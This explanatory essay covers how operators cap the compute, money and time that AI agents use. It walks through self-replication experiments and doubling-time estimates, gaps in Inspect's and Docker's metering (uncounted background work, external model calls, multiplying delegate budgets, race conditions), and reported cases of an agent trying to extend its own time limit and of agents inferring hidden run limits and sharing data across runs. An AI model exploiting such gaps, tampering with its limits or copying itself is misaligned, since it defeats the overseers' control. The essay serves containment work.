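The holdings cap stops the growth at 1,000 servers but doesn't delay it, and the agent can then keep spending $2,000 an hour for as long as it runs. The spending cap has no effect for two hours. The money then runs out within seconds, but by then the agent has had more than 4,000 servers. A spending cap is a poor guide to the most a system can hold, because most of the cost of fast growth comes at the end.

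Only the rate cap slows the agent down, but it sets no maximum, and the agent would have spent about $100,000 by the time it reached 1,000 servers. The rate and spending caps work better together, because the money would run out after 14 hours, when the agent had about 140 servers. Somebody has a reasonable chance of noticing within those 14 hours.

The rate cap turns exponential growth into steady growth only if all the servers share it. If each server may add ten more per hour, the cap changes nothing, because doubling every ten minutes takes only about four additions per hour from each. A lower cap on each server would only lengthen the doubling time. At one addition per server per hour, the total could still double every hour and pass 1,000 in ten hours.

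All three caps also limit only what the operator can count. A spending cap, like the price on computing discussed earlier, misses hijacked computers and money the system earns for itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that when a worm runs on stolen computing power, each additional infection costs the attacker nothing.

### Can AI systems do this?

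AISI also tests whether models have the separate skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), running them on a new machine and keeping access to that machine. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a group of 11 tests, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025.

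Models did best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tests are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously. Success rates on separate skills also overstate how often a model would complete the whole job. If a job has four stages and a model gets through each 60 per cent of the time, it completes all four only 13 per cent of the time.

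Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence on servers they had made easy to break into. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, installed a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, up from 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus has no access to its own weights, so it installed copies of a Qwen model.

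Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B passed through three new machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a chain, in which each copy made one more, so it doesn't directly give a doubling time. But if every copy keeps trying, each attempt takes τ minutes and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p per round, and the doubling time is

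d = τ / log₂(1 + p).

With τ at 54 minutes and p at 33 per cent, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours. A stricter test also requires the model to start the next copy on its own task without help from the experimenters' software. Two Qwen models did this in about 6 per cent of runs, which gives a doubling time of 10.7 hours. If an open model could copy itself as reliably as Opus copied Qwen, the doubling time would be about an hour. These estimates are optimistic because the experimenters told each model where its target was.

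Guan and colleagues ran an AI-driven worm for seven days at a time in an isolated network of 33 machines. Over 15 runs, it spread from one machine to an average of 20.4, which is about 4.4 doublings in a week, or one every 38 hours. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Early growth was presumably faster, since a small network soon runs short of new targets. However, the copies ran their model on a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied. In separate trials, the worm set up its own model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

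AI models would spread more slowly still across household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as cheap television boxes. They expect a doubling time of days. In a simplified test on eight simulated devices, the open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

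The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had set up the test to succeed and that it showed neither hacking nor self-replication. His first objection is largely right. As Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, the simulated devices accepted connections without a login, and the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server. The test is stronger evidence that a model can manage the sequence of steps than that it could survive on such devices.

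The next table compares these cases, using two days for "days" in the last row. It shows the factor by which the number of copies would grow if there were always more machines to take. The table includes a ten-day column because Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth in one hour | Growth in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
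| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | limited only by supply | limited only by supply |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 3.1 times | limited only by supply |
| Qwen, 33% success | 2.2 hours | 1.4 times | limited only by supply |
| Qwen, 6% success | 10.7 hours | 1.07 times | over 5 million times |
| Household devices | 2 days | 1.01 times | 32 times |

A one-hour limit would therefore stop any of the AI systems from growing much, if it applied to every copy. For a system that doubles every 10.7 hours, waiting ten days to respond allows about as many doublings as waiting three minutes did with Slammer.

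The number of machines can also be a misleading measure of how much a system has gained. A network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf once infected more than two million, mostly television boxes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A network that doubled every two days would take six weeks to grow to that size from one device. Renting 40 H100s costs between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A cap of 1,000 machines allows a lot of computing if the machines are H100 servers and very little if they are television boxes, so a cap on holdings should count computing power.

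### What lengthens the doubling time

The supply of suitable hardware is probably the biggest obstacle to fast copying. Each receiving machine needs a powerful graphics processor, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding such machines that are both reachable and poorly protected. They add that capable models are getting smaller and such processors more common, which would shorten the doubling time. Transferring the model also slows copying. The larger Qwen model they tested has weights of about 119 gigabytes, almost 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two and a half hours, and every new copy needs its own transfer.

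A model that cannot access its own weights would have to reproduce in some other way. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several. Copying a file takes little compute, but training a new model on the old one's output takes billions of tokens and days of processor time. Hintze also argues that today's large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect.

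A system that buys its computing power instead of stealing it has to pass identity and payment checks. RepliBench tests this ability with tasks such as passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services require. How much a check slows growth depends on how often a system has to pass it. Suppose a system needs one hour to make a copy and a check takes two days. If the system has to pass the check only once, it can have 1,000 copies after about 58 hours. If every copy has to pass its own check before it can make more, the doubling time rises from one hour to 49 hours, and reaching 1,000 copies takes about 20 days. If a single reviewer handles all the applications and approves five a day, reaching 1,000 copies takes more than six months, because all the copies share the reviewer's rate cap.

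When all copies run under one account, the provider's limit on that account caps the system's holdings, and the system can reach that cap quickly. The provider can also stop every copy at once through the account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls this a choke point, since an agent tied to one host or one verified account can lose everything in a shutdown, however much money it has. Opening more accounts removes the choke point, but each new account may require another identity check.

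Earning money may be the slowest part of an agent's growth. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines an agent as self-funding when its expected income covers its running costs, which include computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. To grow, it must also save enough to pay for another copy, so an agent that only breaks even never multiplies. If a copy costs $50 to set up and each copy earns $5 a day more than it spends, the number of copies doubles every ten days.

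*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy servers and set up copies of themselves on them, and tests the code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market. The agents can complete a purchase without a person, but their growth still depends on what they earn. Real earnings have been tiny so far. In *OpenLife* (2026), a group of language-model agents ran for months and tried to support themselves. None earned money without an assigned task until day 85, when a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for $5. At the prices Air and colleagues give, $5 would pay for two and a half to five hours on the single processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs.

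## How an evaluation framework meters an agent

Every cap needs software that counts something and stops the agent when the count gets too high. AISI runs its tests with its own program, Inspect. In Inspect, a *sample* is one attempt at one problem, and the model usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps the model's commands from affecting anything outside it.

An operator can put six limits on a sample, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes:

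- The *time limit* counts clock time. When it runs out, Inspect cancels whatever is in progress.
- The *working limit* counts clock time minus waiting, for instance for a busy model provider or for a person's approval.
- The *message limit* counts everything in the conversation, including instructions, the model's replies and tool results.
- The *turn limit* counts calls to the model. One turn often adds several messages, because the model can use several tools at once.
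- The *token limit* counts everything the model reads and writes. The operator can choose to count only output, or a mixture such as a tenth of the input plus all the output.
- The *cost limit* converts tokens into dollars, using prices that the operator supplies.

Only the time limit can interrupt the agent mid-step. Inspect checks the token and cost limits when the agent calls the model, and the turn limit after each call. It checks the message limit at each call and whenever the conversation changes, and the working time limit at intervals, such as at model calls.

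None of the six limits counts actions. The message limit comes closest because each tool result is a message, so a conversation limited to 100 messages can't contain more than 100 tool results. But it doesn't restrict what each tool call does, so a single call could still delete a database.

### One run under six limits

Suppose an agent is repairing a program. The conversation starts with two messages totaling 2,000 tokens. In each turn, the model writes 1,000 tokens, including two commands, and their results add another 1,000. Each turn takes a minute of work, plus 30 seconds of waiting because the provider restricts how often the agent can call the model.

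The model rereads the whole conversation on every turn, so it reads 2,000n tokens on turn n. After n turns, the total is 1,000n(n + 2) tokens. Inspect's example price file lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million output tokens, $2.50 per million new input tokens written to the cache and 10 cents per million input tokens reread from it. At these prices, the first turn costs 1.5 cents, and each later turn costs 0.02 cents more than the one before.

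The table shows where each limit would stop this run if it were the only one.

| Limit | Last turn | Clock time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens | 22 | 33 minutes |
| 100 messages | 33 | 50 minutes |
| 40 turns | 40 | 1 hour |
| $1 | 51 | 77 minutes |
| 1 hour of working time | 60 | 90 minutes |
| 2 hours of clock time | 80 | 2 hours |

With all six in place, the token limit ends the run at turn 22. The total is only 483,000 after turn 21, so turn 22 goes ahead and takes it to 528,000, slightly past the 500,000 limit. If the operator had counted only output tokens, the same limit would have allowed 500 turns.

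A different run would reach the limits in a different order. If the agent starts a three-hour test in turn 5, it doesn't call the model again until the test finishes, so the token, message, turn and cost counts stop rising, and the clock limit ends the run after two hours. AISI also suggests a separate timeout for each command, so that one slow command can't use up the whole time limit.

One limit is also a poor substitute for another. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets and found that some operators had relied on a cap on rounds to control spending. When Khan tested such caps, spending reached almost 14 times the intended amount with one provider, whose model wrote longer replies.

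### Work that the meter misses

The working limit makes tests fairer, since a model shouldn't score worse because its provider was busy. But other work can continue while the sample is waiting, and Inspect might not count it toward the limit. The cases UK AISI lists are background processes in the sandbox, commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own, and the work of some agent libraries.

For example, an agent with one hour of working time could start a program in the background and then ask a person a question. If the person answers eight hours later, all eight hours count as waiting, so the program can run that whole time without using any of the agent's hour. An agent that could use more computing time would therefore have an incentive to ask questions that take people a long time to answer.

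AISI therefore advises operators to always set a clock limit alongside a working limit. The two-hour clock limit in the example would end the sample long before the person replied.

When a second model approves the agent's commands or monitors its behaviour, Inspect deliberately doesn't count that model's tokens towards the agent's limits, so a sample can cost more than its cost limit. This seems sensible, because otherwise a closely supervised agent would have fewer tokens left for its task.

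The limits on messages, turns, tokens and cost also depend on the code that uses a resource to report it, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* calls "cooperative" checking. Inspect's own function for calling models reports its use. An agent that found someone else's access key and called a model over the internet would use tokens that Inspect wouldn't count. An agent in the sandbox can't suspend the working limit, however, because only code in the evaluation program can do that.

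### Docker's budget

Docker, best known for software that packages programs into containers, also makes a tool for running agents. Docker's *Budget* describes optional caps on money, tokens and working time. The tool measures working time by adding up how long the agents' turns take, because a clock would also count time the user spent reading or taking a break.

The two kinds of working time probably count parallel agents differently. If ten sub-agents work side by side for six minutes, Inspect counts six minutes, because it subtracts waiting from clock time. Docker adds up the turns, which should come to an hour, so its version is closer to a compute cap than to a time limit.

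A Docker budget covers one session, so twenty sessions capped at 50 cents each can spend $10. Restarting the server also resets the spending count, even if the agent then resumes a saved conversation.

Within a session, though, all agents share one budget. Docker explains that if each agent had its own, a run could multiply its total budget by starting more sub-agents.

### Ten delegates

Suppose an operator allows 500,000 tokens per agent, and an agent hands parts of its task to ten delegates. Each delegate is also an agent, so it gets its own 500,000. Together the eleven agents can use 5.5 million tokens without any of them exceeding its limit. If each of the ten delegates may start ten more, the resulting 111 agents can use 55.5 million.

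This can happen in Inspect if an operator limits only the delegates. When one agent uses another as a tool, Inspect makes a new copy of the delegate's limits for every call, so ten calls to a delegate with a 500,000-token limit can use 5 million tokens. When a delegate reaches its limit, Inspect notifies the main agent, which can then call the delegate again. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a version released in October extended this treatment to certain agents that run inside the sandbox. Previously, the whole sample ended when one of those agents reached its limit.

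A token limit on the whole sample closes this gap, because tokens used by the assistants also count towards it. A message limit applies to the length of each conversation, so under a limit of 100, ten assistants with separate conversations can each have 100 messages.

Separate budgets can also work if the operator caps the number of calls. In an example from Pydantic, which makes a library for building agents, the main agent can call one assistant once, with a limit of 35 model requests, and another twice, with a limit of 18 requests per call. Together, the two assistants can make at most 35 + 2 × 18 = 71 requests.

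### Budgets that have to add up

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a general rule for delegation. It begins with a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition, and the bill came to $47,000.

In their scheme, every agent works under a contract that sets out its inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resources, duration, measures of success and reasons to stop. An agent can write contracts for sub-agents, but only by dividing up its own resources. If the parent has a budget B and gives its k delegates budgets b₁ to bₖ, then

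b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

Ye and Tan call this a *conservation law*. Starting more delegates no longer increases the total budget. The law applies separately to each resource, such as tokens or web searches. If a parent with 500,000 tokens starts ten delegates, they get 50,000 each on average. If one of them starts ten delegates of its own, those ten have to share its 50,000.

The inequality leaves out what the parent spends itself. A parent that uses 100,000 tokens and also hands out 500,000 has kept to it, but the group can use 600,000. Ye and Tan deal with this by also limiting the total consumption of all agents, and they suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and surprises. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) builds the parent's own spending c into the rule:

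c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

The proof that this is enough works up from the bottom of the hierarchy. An agent without delegates uses at most its own budget. If each delegate and the agents below it together stay within that delegate's budget, then the parent and all the agents below it use at most c + b₁ + … + bₖ, which is no more than B. Repeating this step up to the first agent covers the whole hierarchy.

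Ye and Tan tested their version on a chain of three agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. One researched a topic, the next analysed the findings and the third wrote a report. They ran the chain on 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society, both with contracts and without any limits. Under contracts, the agents shared up to 100,000 tokens, saw how many they had left and had limits on individual tools, such as six web searches for the researcher.

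The budgets never added up to more than the total in any of the 50 trials, which was close to guaranteed because the software checked the sum when it handed them out. One agent still used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the software stopped it. The quality of the reports varied much less among runs with contracts than among runs without them, but mostly because one run without them failed very badly.

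An agent can exceed its token budget by up to one call, because software outside the model receives a call's token count only when the call is over. The software can then block the next call, but it can't stop one in progress. If ten delegates work at once, each can be in the middle of a call when its budget runs out, so the group can exceed the total by up to ten calls. Capping the length of each reply keeps this excess small.

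### Spending the same money twice

A shared budget can also be overspent because of timing. Khan gave three delegates one balance of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each model call cost 23 units. All three checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so each saw 60 units and went ahead, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials, but the runs were nearly identical, so they amount to one clear demonstration.

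The remedy is to let only one delegate at a time check the remaining budget and reserve part of it before calling the model. With this change, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. But the software reserved a conservative 31 units per call, so only one delegate could proceed and 37 of the 60 units went unused.

Payments to outsiders are harder to track. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers who may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the software records A as failed and returns its allowance to the parent. B then spends that allowance too, and A's payment later goes through. The workers have made three payments when they were allowed two, although every allocation looked correct at the time. Zhu and Wang propose that an uncertain payment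 should stay charged to the budget until its outcome is proven.

### Telling an agent about its limit

The framework enforces all of these limits from outside the model, so they don't depend on the model's awareness or cooperation. An operator can also state a limit in the instructions and rely on the model to keep to it. Ye and Tan call this *soft enforcement*, as opposed to *hard enforcement*, in which a program halts the agent.

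Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced budgets. *Task budgets* show Claude a countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can finish in an orderly way instead of breaking off partway. These budgets are advisory, and Claude may go over them. *Session budgets* are dollar caps that Anthropic's platform enforces. Once a session reaches its cap, the platform finishes the current request and refuses new ones until the operator raises or removes the cap.

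By 2025 there was evidence that models don't reliably keep to a limit in their instructions. Ye and Tan describe TALE, a 2025 method that states a token budget in the prompt. It cut token use by 68 per cent with little loss of accuracy, but models often exceeded tight budgets. They also cite work on BATS, a 2025 framework for agents that use tools, which found that a larger allowance of tool calls didn't improve results by itself, and that agents had to be aware of the budget to use it well.

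*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of limit in an experiment. A compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, tried to repair each of 136 faulty programs four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens. One condition replaced the sentence about the budget with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to test whether what the budget sentence said mattered.

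| Condition | Average tokens per run | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Cap enforced silently | 630 | 53.5% |
| Cap stated and enforced | 609 | 57.9% |
| Cap enforced, irrelevant sentence | 602 | 60.7% |

Stating the cap lowered average use by only 8 per cent, to about six times the cap, while enforcing it lowered average use by 94 per cent. Most of the average in the second row comes from 121 of the 544 runs, which ran until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. When no cap was mentioned, 136 runs hit that ceiling. The model typically stayed under the stated cap when it solved the problem quickly, and the cap had little effect when it didn't.

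The sentence about the budget also didn't improve performance any more than the irrelevant sentence did. The experiment used small repair jobs and a fairly weak model, and Nabi and colleagues caution that frontier models may respond differently.

Frontier models differ greatly in how well they follow instructions about time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for the whole of a set period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. Fable usually ran over on the shortest request for each task, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested, and usually stopped early on the longest. The agents were asked to fill the time, so running over didn't break a cap, but an operator who relied on Fable to keep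 time would often find that it stopped too early or too late.

Even a model that tries to stay within a limit needs to track how much it has used and estimate how much more it needs. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they could count. Under a clock limit, they often did much better if they saw the remaining time at every turn.

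Predicting what a task still needs is harder. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that five frontier models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, in every environment tested. In runs that eventually failed, when 60 per cent of the budget was gone, the models still mostly predicted that they could succeed. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

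Telling an agent its limit can therefore help it plan and finish tidily, but an operator who needs the agent to stop has to enforce the limit too. The operator also has to keep the agent from tampering with the program that enforces it. In 2024, for example, Sakana AI's research agent tried to extend its own time limit.

An agent may find out about a limit even if it is kept secret. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a 2026 investigation of agents that probably came from internal OpenAI runs. The agents used an outside "heartbeat" signal to work out when their runs would end, and shared information with other runs through public wikis.
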